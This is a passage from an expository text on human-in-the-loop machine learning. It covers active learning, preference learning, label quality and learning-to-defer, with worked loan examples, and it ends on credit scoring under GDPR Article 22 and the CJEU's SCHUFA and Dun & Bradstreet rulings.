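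Diversity sampling reduces the duplication by choosing cases that differ from one another. The software represents each payslip as a list of numbers, so that similar payslips are close together, then picks ones that are far apart. One version repeatedly adds the payslip farthest from everything already chosen or labelled. This can also turn up the unfamiliar forgery, because the choice does not depend on the model's confidence. However, it may also select irrelevant scans, such as an upside-down shopping receipt, because they are unusual.

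Hybrid methods therefore combine uncertainty and diversity. Suppose the budget covers two labels, and the pool also contains a payslip at 0.51 from the same employer as the one at 0.52. Uncertainty sampling would select both of those payslips. A hybrid method might select one of them and the payslip at 0.70, if that came from a different employer.

In practice, most people still use uncertainty sampling. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 144 people who work on language technology. Of the 63 who had used active learning, 87% wanted labels at minimal cost. Respondents described 33 projects since 2020 in which people did the labelling, and 39% of these stopped when the budget ran out. They rated 91% of the projects successful but found active learning itself effective in only 67%. Even 67% may be too high,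 because the researchers recruited partly by writing to 601 people who had published papers on active learning.

The savings from active learning are also hard to predict. Romberg and colleagues cite evidence that it can do worse than labelling a random sample. To find out, the company would have to label a random sample too, which uses up some of the savings. It should probably do so anyway, because active learning deliberately collects hard cases, which misrepresent how common forgeries are and how often the model gets them wrong.

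After training, a lender can use the same uncertainty scores to send doubtful loan applications to a clerk. This changes who decides those applications, whereas active learning changes only the model.

### Correcting the model's reasons

A worker in active learning answers questions without seeing what the model has learned. Interactive machine learning shows users how the model behaves and lets them change that behaviour in short cycles. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, say it is meant for people who know their subject but not the technology. They describe the process as co-adaptive, meaning that the user and the model change in response to each other.

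Some of these systems let users correct the reasons for a prediction as well as the prediction itself. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorts email into work and personal messages. It shows users which words influenced the result and by how much, and lets them change those weights directly.

Suppose a program sorts a user's messages into work and personal, and a colleague called Raj writes about baseball. The program starts with even odds, and has learned that "Raj" is eight times as common in work messages, while "baseball" is twice as common in personal ones. It combines these ratios to get odds of 8 to 2 that the message is about work, or 80%. The user could relabel the message as personal, but that adds only one example and doesn't show which weight was wrong. If the user instead raises the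 weight of "baseball" from 2 to 16, the odds become 8 to 16, and the probability of "work" drops to a third. The new weight also applies to every later message that mentions baseball. This saves a lot of labelling, but it can misclassify work messages if the user's company has just signed a baseball club as a client.

In the study that Teso and colleagues describe, EluciDebug helped users understand the program and adapt it to their needs faster. (Explanations have a different purpose here than on a reviewer's screen, since the user can edit them.)

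Corrections of this kind are especially useful when a model is right for the wrong reason. For example, an image classifier may rely on a watermark that happens to appear in most pictures of one category. It does well on the training images and badly on new ones without the watermark. A forgery detector could make the same mistake if most of the forged payslips in its training data came from one scanner that left a grey line down the page. More labels from that scanner would only strengthen the error, whereas a person who sees the model's explanation can mark the line as irrelevant. The developers can then retrain the model to minimise

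label error + *λ* × reliance on the marked area,

where *λ* sets how heavily to penalise that reliance.

Users can correct an explanation only if they understand it. Designers should show everything that matters to the model's decision without overwhelming the user, but these aims conflict. Teso and colleagues also recommend making changes easy to reverse and always acting on feedback, since people stop giving feedback if it has no effect. They know of no general method that meets all these requirements.

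### Machine teaching and curriculum learning

In machine teaching, an expert chooses the examples, and training can take far fewer of them than in active learning. For example, suppose payroll adjustments explain any gap of up to €37 between the figures on a payslip, and larger gaps are suspicious. The model has to learn this cut-off, which could be any whole number of euros from 0 to 1,023.

An active learner can query the middle of the remaining range each time. Every answer halves the number of possible cut-offs, so the learner needs ten answers (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024). An expert who knows the rule can teach it with only two examples, a gap of €37 marked "fine" and a gap of €38 marked "suspicious".

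The advantage depends on the expert knowing the cut-off and on the model already assuming that there is only one. Many experts can recognise a forgery but cannot say exactly where the cut-off lies. They may do better by answering questions about particular payslips than by designing the perfect lesson.

In curriculum learning, the expert chooses the order of the training examples. The expert might start the model on clean scans with obvious forgeries, then move on to creased payslips and changes to a single digit. Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues treat this as a separate way for people to influence learning, and it can be combined with any of the other methods.

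### Learning from human preferences

Many tasks, such as summarizing a news story, have no correct label, but most people can say which of two summaries they prefer. Learning from such comparisons, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, has become the best-known offshoot of human-in-the-loop machine learning because AI companies use it to train chatbots.

Wu and colleagues describe an early version that trained a model to summarise text. People compared pairs of summaries and chose the one they preferred. The developers used these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which summary people would prefer. They then trained the summariser by trial and error to produce text that the reward model scored highly.

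A common formula for the middle step is

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>),

where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. When a person chooses B instead, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both would change nothing. As Cui and colleagues explain, the method does not assume that either option is ideal, and the trained model can therefore end up performing better than its teachers.

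A model trained on human comparisons learns the preferences of the people who made them. In an early experiment on summaries, the paid labellers often disagreed with the researchers about which summary was better; a later experiment achieved closer agreement. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) objects that these methods fit a model to the combined preferences of a population rather than to how a particular professional works. For example, a loan officer might want an assistant that follows the bank's lending policy, while the labellers rewarded a friendly tone. Labellers who compare two explanations of a refused loan without seeing the file may well choose the clearer one even if it is false.

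Developers can do without human labellers when a program can check the model's answer, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests. Lending decisions can't be checked this quickly. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists training on automatically checked answers as a separate branch from training on human preferences.

### How good are the labels?

A model trained on wrong labels learns the errors. If the test labels are wrong too, its measured accuracy is misleading. Cui and colleagues note that workers paid per label may hurry to earn more, and that even careful ones make mistakes when the interface is imprecise.

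One remedy is to ask several people. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right in

0.8<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90% of cases. That triples the cost, and the company might do better to label three times as many payslips once each. The gain also disappears if the same confusing payslips mislead everyone.

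Agreement between workers is a common measure of quality, but the raw percentage can deceive. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Suppose two workers disagree on 10% of payslips. If half the labels are "forged", chance would produce 50% disagreement, so *α* = 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.8, which is good. If each worker instead marks only 5% of payslips as forged, chance would produce 9.5% disagreement, and *α* is about −0.05. The workers still agree on 90% of payslips, but they never mark the same one as forged.

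### Language models that label data

Language models now do much of this work. They can select cases, write new ones and label them, as Xia and colleagues describe. They can also label the first batch, which avoids the cold start. Using them costs far less than using people. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, found that several leading models could label 50,000 social media posts for a few dollars.

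In Haman's test on 1,000 posts about academic research, in categories such as praise, critique and sarcasm, the best low-cost models matched the reference labels 97–99% of the time. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those that both models and Claude Opus 4.1 labelled the same way. Haman checked the final labels, but the result mainly shows that cheap models can reproduce expensive models' answers on clear cases. Some small models failed even on these cases, including Llama 3.2 3B, which labelled 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts correctly.

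Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) make a better comparison with people in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three researchers independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, following the same written rules as 13 language models. Apart from one older model, the language models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Paid crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less often. The models tended to disagree about the same texts as the researchers did, and clearer rules increased agreement among both people and models.

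Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label should not automatically override a model's label when the two disagree. This is a fair conclusion for careful coders with written instructions, though a person and a model can also agree on a wrong label. A language model helped write the instructions, which may have favored the models, but the main findings held in three studies that used their original, more detailed rules.

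How well models do as annotators depends on the task. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes a study in which people who marked the faulty words in a translation agreed with each other more than with the models. It also discusses a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each match the rest. It becomes unreliable when people seldom agree, which is when a company most needs guidance. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to the instructions shifted the models' labels.

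High agreement can also hide errors that matter. According to Romberg and colleagues, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that using model labels led to wrong statistical conclusions in over a third of cases. One reason is that errors may be spread unevenly. If a model labels 1,000 payslips with 97% accuracy, it makes 30 errors. If 50 of the payslips come from small foreign employers and all 30 errors fall on those, the model is wrong on 60% of them, and the bank would miss this if it looked only at average accuracy.

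Adding people to check the labels does not always help. Haman cites an experiment in which annotators who saw a model's suggestions shifted their labels on subjective tasks. A company that then tested the model against these labels would overstate its accuracy. The Spanish experiment with witness testimony showed a similar effect, but here the effect also distorts the test that should have exposed the problem.

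Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people should write the labeling rules, label a small random sample to find gaps in them, and then concentrate on texts that several language models label differently. This is active learning, with the models selecting texts for people to label. The random sample is important because the models can all agree on a wrong label. People would label far fewer texts, but each decision they made about the rules would affect thousands of labels.

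### What the field counts as success

Most results in Wu and colleagues' survey are gains in accuracy or speed. One program's accuracy at turning instructions into code rose from 64% to 96.8% when people answered its questions. Another tool made annotation 35% faster. In a system for recognising the same pedestrian on different cameras, human feedback raised the standard accuracy score from about 46% to 72%. These figures come from different tasks, so they do not show which method is best, and they do not measure what happened to people the pedestrian system misidentified.

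The survey lists performance, interpretability and usability as the three motives for involving people in language tasks. Cui and colleagues define "human performance" as the ability to give accurate feedback, and treat social bias as an open question about how people and interfaces shape the data. A loan applicant benefits from an accurate and unbiased model, but nobody in these methods has the job of telling her why she was refused or hearing her objection.

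This is easy to miss because "human-in-the-loop" is used for both training and decision-making, as in the recent review *Closing the AI-Loop*. The bank could truthfully advertise a human in the loop because someone once labelled payslips, even if nobody has looked at any applications.

If an applicant proves that the model misread her payslip, the developers can add the corrected example to the training data and retrain the model. The next applicant with a similar payslip may then get a fairer score. The first applicant's refusal still stands until someone with the authority to change it reopens her file.

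## Learning to defer: models that pass some cases to a person

A bank can also have a person review doubtful loan applications before it refuses anyone. Engineers call a model's ability to pass such applications to a clerk a "reject option". The term means that the model can withhold a prediction, not that the bank rejects the loan.

The classic rule for using this option comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Chow assigned a penalty to each wrong answer and a fixed penalty to each withheld answer. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, the best strategy is to withhold an answer whenever the expected penalty for error exceeds the penalty for withholding. If a wrong loan decision costs the bank €1,000 and a clerk's review costs €200, the model should decide only when its chance of error is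 20% or less.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the model's probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. The rule also applies the same penalty for withholding a case regardless of how skilled the clerk who handles it is.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) addressed this second problem in *Predict Responsibly* and called their solution learning to defer. They give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. They proved that Chow's rule is the special case of learning to defer in which the person does equally well on every case.

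One test of learning to defer used American records of reoffending, with a second model standing in for the human. The second model was given data on whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, but 30% of its answers about younger defendants were reversed at random. It was less accurate overall than the first model, but a system that learned to pass it mostly older defendants did better than either model alone. No real judge knows part of the answer in advance, so the test shows that the method can find a reviewer's strengths, but not how large those strengths are in practice.

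### The deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that most later work uses. With a cost for asking the person, it is to defer case *x* if

1 − max<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*Y* = *y* | *x*) > *P*(*M* ≠ *Y* | *x*) + *c*(*x*).

Here *x* is everything the model knows about the case, *Y* is the right answer and *y* stands for each possible answer. The maximum is the probability of the most likely answer, so the left-hand side is the model's chance of error. *M* is the person's answer, *P*(*M* ≠ *Y* | *x*) is the chance that the person gets a case like this wrong, and *c*(*x*) is the cost of asking the person, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision.

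Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about each of two applicants, and asking the clerk is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than five percentage points. The first applicant is self-employed and has sent accounts that the clerk can read but the model can't. The clerk gets 20% of such cases wrong, so the model should defer. The second is a recent graduate with almost no financial history. The clerk gets 40% of those cases wrong, so the model should decide. A plain confidence threshold would treat both applicants the same way because it doesn't include the clerk's error rate.

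### Training the model and the rule together

The most direct way to apply the rule is to train one model on the task, train a second to predict when the clerk will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the first model is too simple to fit everyone. In their example, the data contain two groups, the model can only separate the classes with a straight line, and the expert is always right about the larger group. A model trained by itself on both groups fits neither, whereas one trained together with the deferral rule can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. In similar simulations, joint training raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on average. However, the model may be poor at the cases it passes on, so the bank can't simply let it decide everything when the clerk is ill.

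Joint training needs something to minimise. The number of wrong decisions is a bad target, because it changes in jumps, while training works by small adjustments. Engineers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer, beside "will repay" and "will default". The model divides a total of 1 among the three, and the loss for each training case is

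−log *q*<sub>right answer</sub> − [person was right] × log *q*<sub>defer</sub>,

where each *q* is the share given to that answer, and the bracket equals 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term favours the right answer, and the second favours deferral on the kinds of case that the person gets right.

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the actual errors. Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying and the clerk is right about 80% of similar applicants. The loss is lowest when the model gives 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 to "will repay", 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 to "will default" and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 to "defer". Deferral has the largest share, so the model passes the case to the clerk, which is the right decision because the clerk's chance of error is 20% and the model's is 30%.

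The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn any pattern. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cautions that results of this kind don't show that training a real network will reach the minimum, and that they assume the experts don't change. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, prove a guarantee for restricted types of model, provided some model of that type could make the whole system error-free. Still, training with an inconsistent loss can fail badly. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of the 2017 method on photographs, the model learned never to defer.

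### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Deferral can make a reviewer useful who would otherwise do harm. In the earlier example, software got 100 of 1,000 applications wrong, and a clerk who reviewed them all left 105 errors. Suppose the same clerk now sees only the 200 applications about which the model is least certain, and these contain 60 of the errors. The clerk corrects 40% of the 60, which is 24, and wrongly overturns 5% of the other 140, which is 7. That leaves

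100 − 24 + 7 = 83 errors,

for a fifth of the work.

This agrees with the deferral rule. The clerk's review lowers the error rate on the 200 doubtful applications from about 30% to 21.5%, so deferral is worthwhile as long as asking the clerk costs less than 8.5% of what a wrong decision costs. On the other 800, review would raise the error rate from about 5% to 7.75%.

The result depends on the model being less certain about the files it gets wrong. If the 200 files were a random sample, they would contain about 20 errors. The clerk would correct eight and introduce nine, leaving 101 errors in total. The result also depends on the clerk doing as well on hard files as on ordinary ones. A clerk who caught 30% of the errors among the doubtful files and wrongly overturned 15% of the correct results would leave 103 errors in total. But with only a fifth of the files to read, the clerk would have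 more time for each and might do better than before.

The mix of cases can also affect the reviewer's accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not, without telling them whether they were right. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, people classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% when half were smooth. The researchers suspect that long runs of the same answer made people doubt their judgement, as happens to students when every answer on a test seems to be B, and suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be lopsided.

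When one class is rare, models are likely to defer a disproportionate share of its cases to a person. In chest X-ray data where the rarer class made up 3% of the training images, Pesenti and colleagues found that models set to defer 10% of all scans deferred 38–48% of the scans from that class.

### Two tests on human answers

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on 10,000 small photographs, each of which about fifty people had sorted into a category such as "cat" or "horse". They simulated an average person by drawing at random from these answers. They used half the photographs to learn where people make mistakes and the other half to test joint training against the simpler method of training two models and comparing their confidence.

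| Who decides | Overall accuracy | Share the model decides | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person alone | 95.2% | 0% | – |
| Two separate models | 95.1% | 79% | 96.1% |
| Joint training | 96.3% | 52% | 99.2% |

Only joint training was more accurate than the person, by about one point, and the person still had to label almost half the photographs. The separate models were no more accurate than the person but saved nearly four-fifths of the work. An organisation short of staff might reasonably prefer them.

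Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, measured how much more accurate people were than the model on deferred cases. They tested seven deferral systems on four datasets with human labels. When the best system for each dataset deferred a tenth of the cases, people were 26.5 percentage points more accurate than the model on the deferred photographs and 29.5 points more accurate on the deferred offensive tweets. Because only a tenth of the cases went to people, this raised overall accuracy by about three points. On galaxy images, there was no reliable gain at any deferral rate, and people did worse than the model when the system deferred more than about 30% of the images.

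### Learning about the reviewers

To learn where a clerk goes wrong, a model needs files for which the bank has both the clerk's decision and the right answer. Such records are scarce, and for refused applicants the right answer is missing. Researchers therefore often simulate the reviewers' decisions. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), for example, presents a method for assigning suspected fraud cases to analysts without exceeding what each can handle, and it uses simulated analyst decisions.

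With several reviewers, the standard method needs an answer from each of them on every training case, so ten clerks and 10,000 files would mean 100,000 reviews. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces that number by choosing which reviewers to ask about each case. Adding reviewers can also make the model worse. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trace this to the difficulty of learning which reviewer to trust, and propose picking one confident and correct reviewer for each training case.

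Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy scans in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's method lets a person's chance of error vary over time and estimates it from whether their recent answers were right. It beat standard deferral on photographs, X-rays and hate speech, but the experts were simulated. A bank would have trouble using it, because the bank learns whether a clerk was right only months later, too late to track changes within a day.

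### Language models and the queue for help

A system that defers too much creates a backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that either answers a question or sends it to experts with limited time. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for a review, and an expert is always free, the model should defer whenever its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. As questions pile up, this cut-off falls, because each question sent to the experts delays others. The model might therefore send a loan application to a clerk when the queue is short, but decide the same application itself when the queue is long.

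*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether eight language models ask for help at sensible times. The tasks included predicting whether a lender had approved a loan. GPT-5-mini asked for help half the time when it was about 53% likely to be right, while four other models still asked half the time when they were at least 91% likely to be right. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking, and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly whether to ask 87% of the time, up from 65%. Another model, trained to weigh the penalties step by step, chose correctly nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included the likely accuracy of its prediction, and about 84% of the time when it didn't.

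These eight are no longer the leading models, so the exact figures will date quickly. A more lasting problem is that both studies treat the person as always right, so deferring has a fixed cost, as in Chow's work. In the loan task, the "right" answer was whatever the lender had decided.

### Whose cases go to a person

A single uncertainty threshold can affect some groups much more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers a British lender whose staff see the model's prediction only when it is fairly certain. Groups with little history in the lending data get more uncertain predictions, so their applications take longer and depend more on which loan officer handles them. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.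 The lender would have to show that withholding predictions reduces errors and that milder measures would not be enough. Sargeant and colleagues think it is legally safer to show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they say it is unclear whether this improves decisions.

A model can fairly defer more often for some groups than for others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict pupils' answers to maths questions and withhold about 20% of their predictions. The models withheld 19–22% for each gender, but 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, probably because the older pupils had harder questions. Some applicants may also prefer to have a clerk decide their case than to get a quick automated refusal.

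Deferring the same share of cases from each group would not be enough to make a model fair. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that withholding uncertain predictions can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. For example, suppose a model is wrong about 20 of 100 recent immigrants, but is uncertain about only two of those errors. If it defers 20 cases, including those two, it is wrong about 18 of the remaining 80, and its error rate rises from 20% to 22.5%.

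A system can also be unfair even when its reviewer is fair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged as offensive than other harmless tweets. The gap was 23 points for the model alone and 3 points for a simulated reviewer, but 45 points when a system divided the tweets between them by comparing confidence. In the X-ray data, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral clearly improved accuracy for men but not for women. Madras and colleagues had proposed penalising unequal error rates during training, but *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that their method requires each person's group as an input when the system is in use.

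### Confident errors

In the loan example, 40 of the 100 errors are among the 800 applications that the clerk never sees. A model's confidence can be a poor guide to such errors. Saketos and colleagues had two language models answer a set of medical exam questions, twenty times per question. When all of a model's twenty answers to a question agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

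The system may never detect that a confidence level is unreliable, because it receives the right answer only for questions it defers. If it stops deferring questions at that level too early, it gets no more evidence about them. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it treat each level as unreliable until enough expert answers show otherwise. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes another safeguard, novelty rejection, in which a model passes cases unlike its training data to a person, however confident it is.

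The bank could also check a random sample of the confident decisions, but the usual clerk would be a poor choice of reviewer. A sample of 80 would contain about four errors. The clerk would catch one or two of them and wrongly overturn about four correct results, so the check would mislead the bank. The bank would need a more careful reviewer or, for the loans it granted, would have to wait to see who repays. Applicants outside the sample would still get solely automated decisions, even though a clerk reads the doubtful files.

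## Credit scoring: when a decision counts as solely automated

In Germany, banks already leave doubtful loan applications to a person. In *Crediting Humans*, a study for the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) traced where people take part in the lending process. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors, staff of the financial regulator and representatives of SCHUFA, the credit agency that German banks usually consult. The study covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million.

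### How a German bank decides on a loan

A customer applies for a loan online or at a branch. The bank's software rates the customer using the bank's own data, such as income, spending and account history, and the credit agency's score. That score reflects factors such as payment defaults, credit cards and current loans. The software then displays a recommendation as a traffic light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the software gives no clear recommendation, so the adviser has to involve a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the software.

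The yellow light is a simple form of deferral. According to the interviewees, the software only follows fixed rules that reflect management's decisions, so no model has learned which cases the analyst handles well. A manager who raises the minimum income affects every later applicant, rather than one at a time as an adviser does.

Staff can also bypass the software. One interviewee remembered a home loan for parents on parental leave, which a colleague suggested processing entirely by hand. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the rating system treated him as having no income. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and want to add it to Crootof and colleagues' nine roles, because the adviser takes the case out of the system instead of correcting its output. Unlike Bainbridge's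 operators, these advisers also had information that the computer didn't have.

The same freedom can hurt applicants. One adviser complained that the credit department turns down sound customers because the bank once had a default in their industry. A researcher recalled a bank representative saying that the bank will refuse a loan if the employee has a bad gut feeling, even when everything looks good on paper. Such a refusal involves a human just as meaningfully as the parental-leave loan does, because the legal test is about a person's influence on the result, whether or not that influence improves it.

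Incentives and understanding of the software affect how readily staff depart from its recommendation. An adviser whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts will probably be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on the amount lent. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single bad loan have a reason to follow the recommendation. Many also misunderstood the software, with people who used it every day calling it AI while managers explained that it ran on fixed rules. The difference affects how far to trust it and may determine whether the human-oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies.

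Credit decisions depend heavily on the information entered in the application form. Online forms often have no free-text field, so applicants with unusual circumstances may have no way to describe them. An adviser can help at a branch, but an online applicant may be the only person who handles the information. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation would in effect make applicants their own humans in the loop.

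The lenders' staff insisted that "people make the decisions". But the study did not count overrides or compare the staff's loan decisions with those the software would have made alone. It therefore can't show whether the staff improved the results. It also can't show how often applicants with a red light got a loan anyway, which matters a great deal in European law.

### What Article 22 requires

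Article 22 of the GDPR applies under three conditions. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The article allows such decisions in three cases:

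- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, a person reviews the decision after it is made. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, the bank may automate it only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in either case.

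These rules apply only if the decision is "solely" automated. Under the 2017 guidelines, a token human review does not change that status. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. By that standard, the risk analyst who handles yellow lights is clearly involved, but an adviser who relays red lights may not be.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits these decisions or only gives people a right to object to them. Its wording, a "right not to be subject to" them, and its place in the chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object, suggest a right to object. On that reading, a bank that refuses applicants by machine does nothing wrong until one of them complains. Under the guidelines, however, the bank needs one of the three exceptions before it starts. The structure of the article supports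 the guidelines, because requiring explicit consent would have little point if the decisions were lawful until someone objected. A prohibition also protects people who never learn that software decided their case.

### SCHUFA: the score as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice settled that dispute, and a larger one, in its SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had turned down an applicant, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, who decided for themselves whether to sign a contract. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ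 sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court held that producing a credit score could itself count as a decision, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which met the second condition. On the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. A good score did not guarantee a loan, since the bank might have other reasons to refuse. The Court concluded that the score significantly affected the applicant, even though another company issued the refusal.

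The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to, but it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company. The Court therefore ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly" in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. It added that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone invokes it.

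This means the agency can no longer argue that a bank clerk made the final decision. It now needs its own exception under Article 22. The agency usually has no contract with the applicant, but Article 22 refers to a contract with "a" data controller, so it might argue that a contract with the bank is enough. Germany had a statute on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide that question.

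The bank's position is less certain because the Court ruled on the agency's score, not a rating that the bank calculates itself. A bank with its own software can explain its own rules, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. However, the 2017 guidelines lead to a similar result through different reasoning. Züger and colleagues read the judgment as covering any process in which a person accepts a recommendation without further thought.

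The agency's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use the score. The same score may count as a decision when one bank relies on it heavily, but only as background information when another gives it less weight. An agency can ask its customers not to rely on the score too heavily, but it does not see how their advisers use it.

The Court did not define "strongly", and the clerk's rate of agreement with the score is a poor measure of the score's influence. Suppose 200 applicants score below a bank's cut-off and the clerk refuses 196 of them. The clerk may be copying the score, or may have read every file and found that the score was usually right. The bank could find out by giving the same files to comparable clerks with the score hidden. If they refuse 190, the score made little difference to the total. If they refuse 120, the score probably accounts for about 76 refusals,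 more than a third of the total. No court has required such a test, but it would give the bank much better evidence of the score's influence than a signature on each file.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the applicant can learn

If a score is an automated decision, the applicant can use Article 15 of the GDPR to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means on February 27, 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged CK's finances too weak in an automated assessment. CK sought an explanation, and an Austrian court found that the agency had not given enough information. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, the Vienna authorities decided that the agency had already complied.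 A second Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

According to the judgment, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

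Suppose an agency starts everyone at 300 points, adds one point for every €10 of monthly income, subtracts 80 for each missed payment, and treats 500 as a pass. An applicant earning €2,400 with one missed payment gets

300 + 240 − 80 = 460.

The agency could tell the applicant that she would have scored 540 without the missed payment, or exactly 500 with a monthly income of €2,800. If she never missed a payment, she would then know which entry to dispute. A real score may have many more inputs that affect one another, so many different changes would have led to a pass, and the agency could choose to mention the ones least embarrassing to it.

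Companies cannot refuse to explain a decision just by calling the method a trade secret. If an agency believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's. The Court also ruled that national laws cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. SCHUFA would now find it hard to defend its answer to OQ, which gave a score and an outline of the method.

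An explanation helps with only part of the problem that Züger and colleagues describe. The man with the severance payment could learn from it that the software had counted his income as zero, but he would still need someone with the authority to count the payment as income.

### Attempts to rewrite Article 22

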